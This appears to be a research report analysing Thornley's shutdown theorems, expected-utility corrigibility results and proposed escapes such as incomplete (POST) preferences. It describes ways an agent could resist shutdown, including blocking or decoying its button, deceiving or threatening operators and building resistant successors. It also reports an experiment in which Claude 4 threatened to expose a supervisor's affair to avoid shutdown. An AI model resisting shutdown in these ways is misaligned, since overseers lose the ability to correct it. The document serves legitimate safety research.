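# Escapes from the shutdown theorems: what each gives up and what it costs

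## The shutdown theorems and what they assume

The shutdown problem is to build an artificial agent that is useful and that people can turn off. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program or software that books a company's travel through a web browser. Some agents pose no difficulty. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information about its off-switch and no way to reach it, so only its operators determine whether it runs. The problem arises with agents that can model their own shutdown and influence it. Nearly any goal gives such an agent a reason to stay on, because, as the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

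Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, a paper addressed to decision theorists, splits the task into three requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. The agent does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
3. Otherwise, the agent pursues its goals competently.

Any attempt to prevent or cause the pressing counts as interference.

Installing a button satisfies the first requirement at most. Engineers can wire an agent so that a signal from the button halts it, but this gives them control only as long as the button works, they can reach it, and they want to press it when they should. A capable agent could block the way to the button or replace it with a decoy. It could hide behavior that would alarm its operators, talk them out of pressing, make promises or threats, or build copies of itself that have no button. In most of these cases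 the agent never violates the first requirement, since nobody presses the button. The second requirement also forbids the agent from trying to get the button pressed, because an agent that wants this and cannot press the button itself may behave badly on purpose until somebody does. The third requirement rules out an agent that does nothing at all. Thornley's practical reason for insisting on it is that if developers can have either a shutdownable agent or a useful one, some of them will build the useful one.

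The formal study of the problem goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper uses the term for a wider property than accepting shutdown. A corrigible agent cooperates with correction in general, which includes repairing broken safety measures, not deceiving its programmers, and building only corrigible successors. The paper lists five conditions for a shutdown button, and Thornley's three requirements cover all but the one about subagents and successors.

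The shutdown theorems show that agents meeting a few stated conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button. This is discouraging because the conditions look modest. But the theorems also show where to look for a solution, since an agent that reliably leaves its button alone must break at least one of the conditions. We can therefore be no more confident that an agent will leave the button alone than that it breaks one of them. In this report, an escape is a proposal that gives up one of the conditions or one of the three requirements.

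### Preference, indifference and preferential gaps

All the theorems concern preferences, but only in a minimal sense. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, defines preferences by behavior, which implies nothing about feelings. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when X and Y are the options, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

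There are two ways to lack a preference, and much of the literature on escapes depends on the difference between them. Thornley's example is ice cream. A customer always takes mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, which is a preference. Offered two identical scoops of plain mint, the same customer takes either. This is indifference, and it is fragile: put chocolate chips on one scoop and the customer takes that one every time. Now offer pistachio and plain mint. Again the customer goes sometimes one way and sometimes the other. But replace the plain mint with mint choc chip, and the customer still goes either way, even though the mint has improved. That is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one of the options. (It need not survive every change. Raisins in the mint might send this customer straight to the pistachio.)

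No single numerical scale can represent the customer's preferences. If pistachio scores the same as mint and the same as mint choc chip, then the two mints must score the same, but the customer prefers one of them. An agent with no gaps in its preferences satisfies a condition called Completeness, which means that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

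The options in the theorems are possible lives of the agent, called trajectories. Each trajectory is written as a sequence of states and actions, and its length is the time at which the agent shuts down. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that wrongly believes it can jam the shutdown button will choose as if it could.

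### The result for expected-utility maximizers

Soares and colleagues studied agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent scores every outcome with a number, weights each score by its probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. In their model, the agent takes a first action, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it, and the agent takes a final action. The programmers supply a working utility function, which is their possibly flawed first attempt at writing down what they want, and a second function that rewards shutting down. The first function applies if the button isn't pressed. If it is pressed, the second gives the agent a fixed utility *c* for shutting down and less for refusing.

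This meets the first requirement for any *c*, since shutting down is always the best response to a press. The second requirement is where the size of *c* begins to matter. Suppose the agent's ordinary first action is worth *v* if the button stays unpressed, and leaves it unpressed with probability *p*. A second action interferes. It costs χ, so that it is worth only *v* − χ, but it raises the probability of no press by δ. The expected utilities are:

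- ordinary action: *p*·*v* + (1 − *p*)·*c*
- interfering action: (*p* + δ)·(*v* − χ) + (1 − *p* − δ)·*c*

Rearranging shows that the agent interferes whenever the shutdown payoff *c* is less than *v* − χ − *p*χ/δ. This is the first theorem, that an agent will give up utility to prevent the press if its shutdown payoff is too low. The second theorem covers payoffs that are too high. If an action gives up the same utility χ but raises the probability of the press by δ, the agent takes it whenever *c* is greater than *v* − χ + *p*χ/δ, and so gives up utility to cause the press.

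Suppose *v* is 100, the chance of no press is one half, and interference lowers *v* by 5 and shifts that chance by 0.4 in either direction. The agent then prevents the press if *c* is below 88.75, causes it if *c* is above 101.25, and leaves the button alone in between. If interference lowers *v* by only 0.1, as it might for a more capable agent, the safe range shrinks to between 99.775 and 100.025. As Soares and colleagues point out, the less the agent loses by manipulating the button, the closer *c* must come to an exact balance. Adding a penalty for resistance to the working utility function doesn't solve this, because the penalty is just another loss that a low enough *c* outweighs.

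*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online exposition of the 2015 paper, derives the same results from casino bets, which shows that they don't depend on anything specific to shutdown. A gambler who faces a coin toss between $100 and $10 should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if the chance of winning it rises to three in four, because the expected winnings go up from $55 to $70. If both prizes are $100, the gambler has no reason to give up any money to change the odds. Likewise, an expected-utility maximizer has no incentive to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed only if it expects the same utility either way.

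Thornley calls this balance a knife edge. One proposal tries to maintain it by designing agents that stay exactly indifferent to the button. Thornley's three theorems reach similar conclusions from premises weaker than expected-utility maximization. They leave much less hope that agents could avoid the problem by falling short of that demanding ideal.

### First Theorem: a preference about the button becomes action

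The First Theorem connects what an agent prefers to what it does. It concerns what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent can Leave the button alone, try to Prevent a press, or try to Cause one. For example, the agent might expect a press with probability 0.5 if it chooses Leave, 0.1 if it chooses Prevent and 0.9 if it chooses Cause. The theorem requires only that a press be least likely under Prevent and most likely under Cause. The choice affects the future only through whether the button is pressed. Once that is settled, the probabilities of what follows are the same for all three actions, so the agent gives up nothing else by interfering.

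Write U for the future that the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P for what it expects if someone presses it. According to the theorem, an agent that prefers U to P will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers P to U will reliably choose Cause. The conclusion holds for agents that satisfy six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence.** Whether the agent prefers X to Y does not depend on what else is available.
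- **Transitivity.** If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- **Better Chances.** The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower chance of X.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between two things, moving probability from one to the other leaves it indifferent between the resulting lotteries.
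- **Backward Induction.** The agent thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would choose or receive next after each action, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent does not care in itself whether it tried to interfere, only about what else happens.

Most of these conditions are familiar from decision theory. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the first three as menu-independence, transitivity and monotonicity, and describes the fourth as a weakened form of the independence axiom. Philosophers and economists have disputed most of them as standards of rational choice. Amartya Sen disputed menu-independence, Larry Temkin transitivity, Lara Buchak independence, and Ken Binmore backward induction. An engineer, though, needs to know whether a trained agent will satisfy a condition,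 and it may well do so even if the condition is not a requirement of rationality.

In setting up his framework, Thornley makes a seventh assumption that is not on the list: the agent never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another available one. This is easy to overlook because it sounds like part of what "prefer" means. It very nearly is under the behavioral definition, but that definition covers only choices between two options, and a shutdown-influencing state offers three. Without this assumption, an agent could prefer Prevent to Leave and still choose Leave, and the other six conditions would imply nothing about its behavior. Proposals for agents that do not maximize give up this assumption.

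The proof goes in four steps.

1. The futures in which someone presses the button differ only in what the agent did beforehand: it chose Leave, Prevent or Cause. Since the agent does not care about that in itself, it is indifferent between all three versions of P. The same goes for the three versions of U. This step uses the fourth and sixth conditions.
2. By Transitivity, if the agent prefers U to P in any one version, it does so in every version.
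3. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers U to P also prefers a lottery with a 0.1 chance of P to one with a 0.5 or a 0.9 chance of P. By Backward Induction, those lotteries are how it sees Prevent, Leave and Cause. So it prefers Prevent to both of the others.
4. By the unlisted assumption, the agent never chooses either of the others. It chooses Prevent every time.

Swapping U and P gives Cause by the same steps. The proof relies on Option Set Independence throughout, because it refers to "the agent's preference between U and P" without specifying what other options are available.

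The strength of the preference doesn't matter. An agent with a slight preference for staying on interferes as reliably as one that values nothing else, because interfering has no downside in this setting. Neither half of the theorem applies to an agent with no preference between U and P, whether it is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

Thorstad disputes how much this tells us about real danger. He objects that the agent in the theorem has not yet been asked to do anything. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to, so it has an unconditional preference for eating and a conditional one for obeying. Thorstad thinks the theorem may adequately describe the language models that Schlatter and colleagues tested, which kept solving math problems after a notice that shutdown was coming. He denies that it describes an agent that has received an urgent request to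 stop. Such a request is evidence that continuing will turn out badly, so the agent may come to prefer being off. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also not be indifferent between a history in which it defied a request and one in which it complied.

The objection challenges how the theorem is used more than the theorem itself. Caring about defiance amounts to dropping the sixth condition, which is one of the ways out that Thornley considers. The argument from evidence does not escape the theorem, because an agent that comes to prefer P will reliably choose Cause. Thorstad can accept that, since his version of the problem omits the ban on causing shutdown, but the agent still fails the second requirement as Thornley states it. The evidence also sways only an agent whose own goals make the feared outcome bad. Thorstad grants that a defender of the theorem's importance could assume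 agents largely unconcerned with human preferences, but replies that this assumption needs its own argument, which seems right. A shutdown request also comes late, and an agent that has hidden its misbehavior may never receive one.

### Second Theorem: a discriminating agent has many such preferences

An agent that never cared about its button would be safe from the First Theorem, but the Second Theorem gives a reason to expect that useful agents will often care. Its conditions are Option Set Independence and Transitivity again, plus Completeness. If an agent that meets them lacks a preference between X and Y, it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. The same holds with X and Y reversed.

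The proof has two steps. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them. If it prefers an improved version of X to X, then by Transitivity it also prefers the improved version to Y, and the proofs of the other cases are similar.

An agent built to discover facts is useful only if it generally prefers finding more facts to fewer, at least among trajectories of the same length. Suppose there are six short trajectories, in which it finds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 facts before shutdown, and six long ones with the same totals. Within each group, it prefers more facts to fewer. Pairing each short trajectory with each long one gives 36 pairs. In how many of them can the agent lack a preference?

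The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Suppose it lacked a preference between a short trajectory and each of two long ones. By Completeness it would be indifferent between the short one and each long one, and so by Transitivity it would be indifferent between the two long ones. But it prefers whichever long one has more facts. So it can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one, and likewise between each long trajectory and at most one short one. That leaves at least 30 pairs in which the agent prefers one trajectory to the other.

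Even in the best case, the agent sometimes has a reason to influence whether its button is pressed. In this case, it is indifferent between a short and a long life whenever they contain the same number of facts, which is about as close to neutrality on shutdown as Completeness allows. It still prefers the longer life in 15 of the remaining 30 pairs and the shorter life in the other 15, so it has a reason to keep the button unpressed in some circumstances and to get it pressed in others. The problem gets worse if the agent distinguishes more levels of success. With 100 levels instead of six, it can lack a preference in at most 100 of 10,000 pairs.

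The argument does not need such a tidy ranking. Thornley's companion paper, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, gives the smallest version. There are one short trajectory and two long ones, and the agent prefers the second long one to the first. If the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of the long ones. A single preference between two trajectories of equal length therefore forces a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

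Thornley says the first two theorems together suggest that useful agents with complete preferences will often interfere. They don't prove it, because an agent could have preferences between many pairs of prospects but rarely face a choice between them. How often it would choose between unequal prospects of shutdown and survival depends on its environment, which the theorems don't specify. They do rule out an agent that discriminates finely among lives of equal length, has complete and transitive preferences that do not vary with the options, and is still neutral about when it shuts down.

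### Third Theorem: a patient agent pays to interfere

The First Theorem assumes that an agent gives up nothing by interfering with the shutdown button. In practice it usually gives up something, such as time it could have spent finding facts, so an agent with only a mild preference about shutdown might not bother to interfere. Thornley's Third Theorem addresses this possibility, and its result depends on the agent's patience, meaning its willingness to accept less now for enough more later.

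The theorem needs a little more structure than the others. A number, called a utility, records how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep, so that ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ stands for a life in which the agent scores 6 and then 2 and shuts down at the third step. Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness carry over. A new condition, Pareto Indifference, requires the agent to be indifferent between two trajectories that have the same score at every timestep and the same moment of shutdown. The last condition is Patience. To state it, compare three versions of one life:

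- **Even:** the agent scores *i* at some early step and *j* at some later one.
- **Saving:** it scores *e* less at the early step and *k* times *e* more at the later one.
- **Spending:** it scores *e* more at the early step and *l* times *e* less at the later one.

The three lives are the same everywhere else. The agent is patient with respect to these trades if it prefers Saving to Even and Even to Spending. An agent that never had such preferences would pursue whatever the next step offered, and since each new action begins a new step, to an observer it would seem to flail.

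A fourth life, Cut Short, matches Even up to the later step, when someone presses the button. By Completeness, the agent prefers Even to Cut Short, prefers Cut Short to Even, or is indifferent between them.

If the agent prefers Even to Cut Short, then since it also prefers Saving to Even, by Transitivity it prefers Saving to Cut Short. It will give up *e* early on to avoid being off later. If it prefers Cut Short to Even, then since it also prefers Even to Spending, it prefers Cut Short to Spending, and will pass up an extra *e* early on to be off later. If it is indifferent between Even and Cut Short, both results follow. In every case the agent accepts an early loss to control the button later. The more patient it is, the smaller *k* and *l* can be, and so the larger the sacrifice *e* it will make for a later gain of a given size.

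Thornley illustrates this with the fact-finding agent, which gets one unit of utility per fact. Any minimally useful agent should prefer finding nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now and nothing at the next. This takes little patience, since the agent gains slightly more than two facts later for every fact it gives up now. So the agent prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. Suppose it is also indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, which differ only in an idle step before the end. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It will therefore give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second and find 101 facts then. It can use all the resources that would have gone into finding the 50 facts to keep the button unpressed.

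The example assumes indifference about the idle step, which the theorem does not require. This assumption determines whether the agent interferes to prevent shutdown or to cause it. The general theorem shows only that a patient agent will make sacrifices to do one or the other.

The theorem establishes how an agent ranks whole lives, but predicting what the agent will do requires two more things. The agent must have a chance to interfere without sacrificing more than it is willing to, and the unlisted assumption is needed again to get from the ranking to a choice. Thornley thinks the required sacrifice will often be small enough, because many ordinary-looking tasks reward patience and a patient agent would sacrifice a lot to interfere. That is a reasonable judgment about the world, but the proof doesn't establish it.

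### What the theorems do without

None of Thornley's three theorems assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. The First places a few conditions on how the agent handles risk, all weaker than expected utility theory, and the Second and Third place none.

None of the three theorems assumes continuity either. Under continuity, if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it is indifferent between Y and some gamble between X and Z, so nothing is infinitely better than anything else. An agent violates continuity if no amount of one consideration makes up for any loss of another, but it can still satisfy every condition of all three theorems. Dropping continuity is therefore not enough to escape them. To do that, a design that gives shutdown this kind of priority must also break one of their conditions, most obviously the agent's indifference to whether it tried to interfere.

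The First Theorem does not assume completeness, but the other two do. The First Theorem therefore still applies to an agent with preferential gaps wherever it has a preference about the button, but the argument that it must have many such preferences no longer applies. In a first pass through the conditions, Thornley found none that an agent could clearly violate and still be both useful and shutdownable.

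In the table, "implied" means that the condition follows from expected-utility maximization or from the 2015 model. "For action only" means that the theorem holds without the condition, but the condition is needed to draw any conclusion about behavior.

| Assumption | Expected-utility result (2015) | First Theorem | Second Theorem | Third Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
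| Transitivity | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Implied | No | Yes | Yes |
| Better Chances | Implied | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Implied | Yes | No | No |
| Backward Induction | Implied | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Only after a press | Yes | No | No |
| Interference is free (part of the setting) | No | Yes | No | No |
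| A utility for each timestep, with Pareto Indifference | No | No | No | Yes |
| Patience | No | No | No | Yes |
| The agent never chooses an action it disprefers (unlisted) | Implied | Yes | For action only | For action only |
| Continuity | Implied | No | No | No |
| Full expected-utility maximization | Yes | No | No | No |

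## How to judge a proposed escape

Thornley suggests asking two things about each condition in the shutdown theorems: whether engineers could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help to keep the agent shutdownable. These questions miss some failures that the theorems don't cover, such as a button that nobody maintains. A fuller assessment of an escape takes five checks:

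1. Which assumption or requirement does the proposal give up?
2. Does what remains still lead the agent to interfere?
3. Which new failures appear?
4. Would training for capability bring the assumption back?
5. What evidence is there that the proposal works?

The order saves effort. If the agent still interferes, it hardly matters how cheap the proposal is or how well it survives training.

### The fact-finding case

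A single decision problem makes the proposals easier to compare. An agent that discovers facts can Leave its shutdown button alone, try to Prevent a press, or try to Cause one. If it chooses Leave, it finds 50 facts now and expects a press with probability 0.5. Either interference uses time and computing power, so the agent finds only 40 facts now. Prevent lowers the probability of a press to 0.1, and Cause raises it to 0.9. If nobody presses the button, the agent finds 100 more facts and the run ends. If somebody does, the agent shuts down and finds no more.

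| Action | Facts now | Chance of a press | Total if pressed | Total if not pressed | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 50 | 0.5 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| Prevent | 40 | 0.1 | 40 | 140 | 130 |
| Cause | 40 | 0.9 | 40 | 140 | 50 |

A plain maximizer, which cares only about the expected total, chooses Prevent. It gives up 10 facts to lower the chance of a press by 0.4, which is worth 40 facts to it when 100 are at stake. It would give up any number below 40. With fewer than 25 facts still to come, interfering would lose more facts than it gained, and the same agent would choose Leave.

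Interfering leaves the agent with 10 fewer facts, whatever happens to the button, so it can benefit the agent only by changing the odds of running for a short time or a long time. Thornley uses a similar but smaller example, in which an agent that cares only about paperclips gives up one paperclip to raise its chance of running for another step from 0.1 to 0.9.

### What the proposal gives up

Agents with preferential gaps violate Completeness. Agents kept indifferent to the button by a varying correction to their utilities violate Option Set Independence, as Thornley points out. Impatient agents violate Patience and may also fail the third requirement, since a useful agent has to plan ahead. Agents with an aversion to interference violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Agents that do not maximize violate the unlisted assumption that an agent never chooses an action it disprefers.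 An agent that wants to be shut down need not violate any of the conditions, but its designers give up part of the second requirement, the ban on causing a press.

Backward Induction, Better Chances and Transitivity are poor candidates to drop.

An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead. In the fact-finding case it would compare 50 facts with 40 and leave the button alone, which is what we want. But it would also see no point in starting an experiment whose results come later, so it would be of little use. The condition is also less demanding than its name suggests, because even an agent that makes a plan and sticks to it can satisfy it by predicting that it will do so.

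Thornley calls Better Chances a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. An agent that violated it might prefer 150 facts to 50 and still not care whether its chance of getting 150 was 0.9 or 0.5, so it would have no reason to choose a reliable method over an unreliable one. It seems simpler to remove the agent's preference for staying on longer than to keep that preference and try to confine the violation to the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, so that the agent never acts to make staying on more likely. An agent with no preference between being on and being off can satisfy Better Chances and still have no reason to interfere with the button.

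In 2024 Thornley thought developers could perhaps train useful agents that violate Transitivity, but he couldn't see how this would keep them shutdownable. (He had the same doubt about Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.) Suppose an agent prefers Prevent to Leave, Leave to Cause, and Cause to Prevent. Each action is worse than one of the others, and nothing in this cycle favors Leave. In his later paper, Thornley also treats Transitivity as probably necessary for pursuing goals competently, so developers might have to work against ordinary training to remove it.

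One kind of intransitivity would help, but it amounts to giving up Completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between any short life and any long one, but prefers more facts to fewer among lives of the same length. If we called this lack of preference indifference, the indifference would not be transitive. But a lack of preference that persists when one option is improved is by definition a preferential gap, which violates Completeness.

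### Whether the agent still interferes

An agent must violate at least one of a theorem's conditions to leave the button alone reliably, but violating one is not enough. Most of the conditions cover every lottery the agent could face, so a single exception counts as a violation. An agent whose only preferential gap is between two ways of formatting a report would violate Completeness, yet it could still resist shutdown at every opportunity.

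The violation has to hold wherever the agent could otherwise gain by interfering. Adding chocolate chips leaves the ice cream customer's gap between pistachio and mint in place, but adding raisins closes it. Thornley calls preferences like these locally incomplete. Suppose the fact-finding agent lacks a preference between a short life and a long one unless their totals differ by more than 60 facts. In the fact-finding case they differ by 100, so it prefers the long life and, by the First Theorem, will reliably prevent a press whenever it can do so without giving anything up. Developers who had tested it only with differences of 20 or 30 facts would have seen no preference.

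Thornley's own proposal therefore requires gaps that no improvement can close, however large. He sees no reason to think that incompleteness has a maximum size. He seems right about which preferences are possible, but that doesn't settle whether training on a limited range of stakes produces a gap that holds at much higher ones.

Researchers disagree about which situations matter. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to a set of circumstances, because different behavior may be desirable in different ones. For arguments about existential risk, he considers only circumstances where the agent's actions would cause an existential catastrophe. On this view, ignoring a shutdown notice during a harmless math exercise is not yet a failure that matters. This is a fair way to judge how much risk the theorems establish. It is less useful to an engineer, who would need the agent to recognize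 dangerous circumstances correctly and could not safely test it in them.

A proposal may also restrain an agent without removing its reason to interfere. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that is penalized for deceiving its programmers. If the agent still gains by changing the programmers' beliefs, it has a reason to search for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers regard any code that runs such a search as dangerous, even if the programmers expect the search to find nothing. So we need to know whether the agent would gain from finding a new method of interference, as well as whether the proposal blocks every known one.

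### New failures

**Neglect of the button.** An agent that lets its button's wiring decay is not trying to prevent a press, so it meets the second requirement as stated, though it is not corrigible in Soares and colleagues' wider sense. If fixing a loose wire takes effort that would otherwise yield five facts, an agent that counts only facts will leave the wire loose. An agent can also block its button by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site is convenient. He proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. This works well against such accidents, but the buttons can still all decay if nobody has a reason to maintain them.

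**Successors that resist shutdown.** An agent that doesn't resist shutdown may still create helpers that do, which is why Soares and colleagues have a separate condition for successors. Thornley is less worried, because the easiest way for an artificial agent to get help is to copy itself, and exact copies would share its attitude to shutdown. To make capable helpers with different preferences, it would probably have to set up a training process, which people could watch for. His argument is weaker when the agent can get help from systems that somebody else has already trained, since it could then find a helper that resists shutdown without having to train one.

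An escape that removes an agent's incentive to stay on may give it an incentive to get itself turned off. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defend agents whose goal is shutdown. They treat the incentive to manipulate people into shutting the agent down as one major challenge to their proposal, though they argue that it is not so serious. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes other dangers of the same goal. The agent might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first release other AI systems to make sure it stays off. It might also delay shutting itself down when it could do so, with unwelcome results in the meantime.

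**Influence on the people who decide.** An agent can avoid shutdown without touching the button by influencing whoever would press it. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. That is clearly interference, but other cases are harder to classify. Thornley notes that an agent resists shutdown if it avoids early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. A proposal that depends on the agent drawing this distinction faces the difficulty of saying what people want.

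**Lost usefulness.** Thorstad uses the term "safety tax" for performance that developers sacrifice for safety. In the fact-finding case, a plain maximizer expects 30 more facts from Prevent than from Leave. Those 30 facts aren't part of the tax, because the agent gains them by overriding its operators and the third requirement covers only competence in other respects. If the agent left the button alone but found 30 facts where it could have found 50, the missing 20 would count as lost usefulness.

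Some measures of usefulness don't count such losses. Thorstad discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. They scored each agent against the most coins it could have collected in a run of the same length. An agent that stops early can therefore get a perfect score with very few coins. If its users would have been happy for it to continue, the score leaves out the coins they missed.

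### Whether the escape survives training

Greater capability can undo a design, for example when an escape depends on the agent having a false belief. An agent certain that it cannot affect the button never believes it can interfere. In the fact-finding case, it would put the chance of a press at 0.5 whatever it did. It would then expect 100 facts from Leave and 90 from either kind of interference, so it would choose Leave. Thornley gives several reasons not to rely on such beliefs. Developers may find them hard to instill, and the agent may discover in deployment that they are false. If it doesn't, it may adjust its other beliefs to fit them. An agent certain that shutdown is impossible, for example, might revise its beliefs about the laws of physics. Since a capable agent needs accurate beliefs about its environment, training for capability works against this kind of escape.

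Training can also restore the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. Developers often train agents in environments where the agent can always tell which state it is in. In these environments, at least one optimal policy makes a fixed choice in each state. An agent trained to optimality may therefore learn to choose the same way every time, which counts as having complete preferences under Thornley's behavioral definition. He proposes changing the training environment to avoid this. But even if that works, developers who later train the same agent for a commercial task by ordinary methods could undo it without noticing.

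The agent might also restore the completeness assumption by changing its own preferences. Some agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps, series of trades that leave them paying for something they could have had for free. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could protect itself equally well by making a plan and sticking to it. This removes one reason for the agent to change its preferences, but training might still change them.

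### What counts as evidence

A proof can establish what an agent with certain preferences would do, but it takes experiments to establish that a trained agent has those preferences. The experiments are informative only if the agent can interfere with its button and would gain by doing so. A plain maximizer with 20 facts still to come would leave its button alone in every trial, but with 100 to come it would choose Prevent every time.

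How far we can extrapolate from a test depends on how agents generalize. Thorstad examines a model by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. Training then places no constraint on the rewards the agent assigns to states it never visited, and one can construct new situations in which it will very probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because current models learn general features of situations. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. If he is right, good behavior in tests is some evidence of how a model will behave in untested situations. This evidence is weakest where the stakes are far higher than in any test. The study Thorstad considers the most comprehensive on shutdown resistance included no task in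 which a model could do significant harm.

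## Incomplete preferences

The Second Theorem applies only to agents with complete preferences, so Thornley proposes training agents to have preferential gaps. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), is that the agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. A POST-agent that looks for facts always chooses a long life with 150 facts over a long life with 140. Between a long life with 150 facts and a short one with 50, it sometimes chooses the long life and sometimes the short one, and it would still do so if the long life had a million facts.

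The proposal's main attraction is that the agent's preferences among trajectories of the same length can be almost anything. Thornley's argument that the agent will allow shutdown applies equally to an agent that wants only paperclips and to one that wants money in its user's bank account. He excludes only agents that value acts of resistance for their own sake. To make an agent reliably averse to resisting shutdown, developers have to convey complicated human preferences about what counts as resistance. By contrast, POST is a short formal condition, and Thornley expects simple conditions to be easier to instill.

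### From lives to lotteries

POST concerns lives whose lengths are certain, but an agent in the world chooses between lotteries. Thornley classifies pairs of lotteries by which lengths are possible under each. Two lotteries are same-length if exactly the same lengths have positive probability under both, even if the probabilities differ. In the fact-finding case, Prevent and Cause are same-length because a short life and a long one are both possible under each. Two lotteries are different-length if they share no possible lengths, and part-shared-length if they share some but not all.

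He then argues that a POST-agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. The argument needs one extra condition, Negative Dominance, under which an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. When the lotteries differ in length, a POST-agent has no such preference between outcomes, so it has no preference between the lotteries.

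Part-shared lotteries are harder. Thornley shows that one plausible rule for choosing between them leads to cyclic preferences. The rule is to prefer an option if it sometimes gives a better life of the same length and never gives a life the agent disprefers. For example, it favours a short life with 3 facts for certain over an option that gives a short life with 2 facts two times in three and a long life with 5 facts otherwise. In the table, three states of the world are equally likely, and each row is an option.

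| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, short | 3, short | 3, short |
| B | 2, short | 2, short | 5, long |
| C | 1, short | 4, long | 4, long |
| D | 3, long | 3, long | 3, long |
| E | 5, short | 2, long | 2, long |
| F | 4, short | 4, short | 1, long |

Each option is better than the one below it in two states and is not dispreferred in the third. F compares with A in the same way. So the agent would prefer A to B, B to C, and so on back to A, which is impossible if its preferences never form a cycle. Under a last condition, Non-Arbitrariness, an agent with any preferences between part-shared lotteries would have them in cases as clear-cut as these. The agent therefore has no preferences between part-shared lotteries.

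Non-Arbitrariness is a reasonable requirement for an agent with orderly preferences, but a trained network may well have some preferences that fit no pattern. As a fallback, Thornley suggests that developers could train for this property directly, using the same method as for POST.

### Neutrality and Neutrality+

The next condition is called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Thornley explains it with a free ice cream whose flavor depends on the spin of a wheel. You have no preference between any two of the flavors, and the server offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. You would decline whether you were exactly indifferent between the flavors or had preferential gaps between them.

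Now replace flavors with lengths of life. A POST-agent lacks a preference between lives of different lengths, so it won't pay to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this property Neutrality. Stated exactly, if two lotteries are same-length, and the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second conditional on every possible length and higher conditional on at least one, then it reliably chooses the first. (Sami Petersen, in unpublished work that Thornley reports, derives the same property from POST and a different condition.)

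Neutrality is enough to make the fact-finding agent leave the button alone, because with either kind of interference it would end up with 10 fewer facts at both lengths.

But many ordinary choices are not so one-sided. Suppose one plan finds 1 fact now and nothing later, and another finds nothing now and 3 facts later. The first is better if the life is short and the second if it is long, so Neutrality doesn't apply. A useful agent has to make such trade-offs, and for this Thornley derives a stronger property, Neutrality+. For same-length lotteries X and Y with finitely many possible lengths, the agent reliably chooses X over Y whenever

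Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

Here X_l is the lottery X conditional on a life of length *l*, u_l(X_l) is its expected utility, and the sum runs over all possible lengths. An expected-utility maximizer would multiply each term by the probability of that length under the lottery, but Neutrality+ omits these probabilities.

The derivation assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility within each length, which gives a separate utility scale for each. Adding the scales together requires a common unit, which Thornley finds with a method from Frank Ramsey. The method compares two lotteries that each give a short life or a long one with equal chances. The agent finds one fact only if its life is short in the first lottery, and only if its life is long in the second. If it is exactly indifferent between the lotteries, it values a fact in a short life as much as a fact in a long one. Developers can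 train in this indifference or a different exchange rate.

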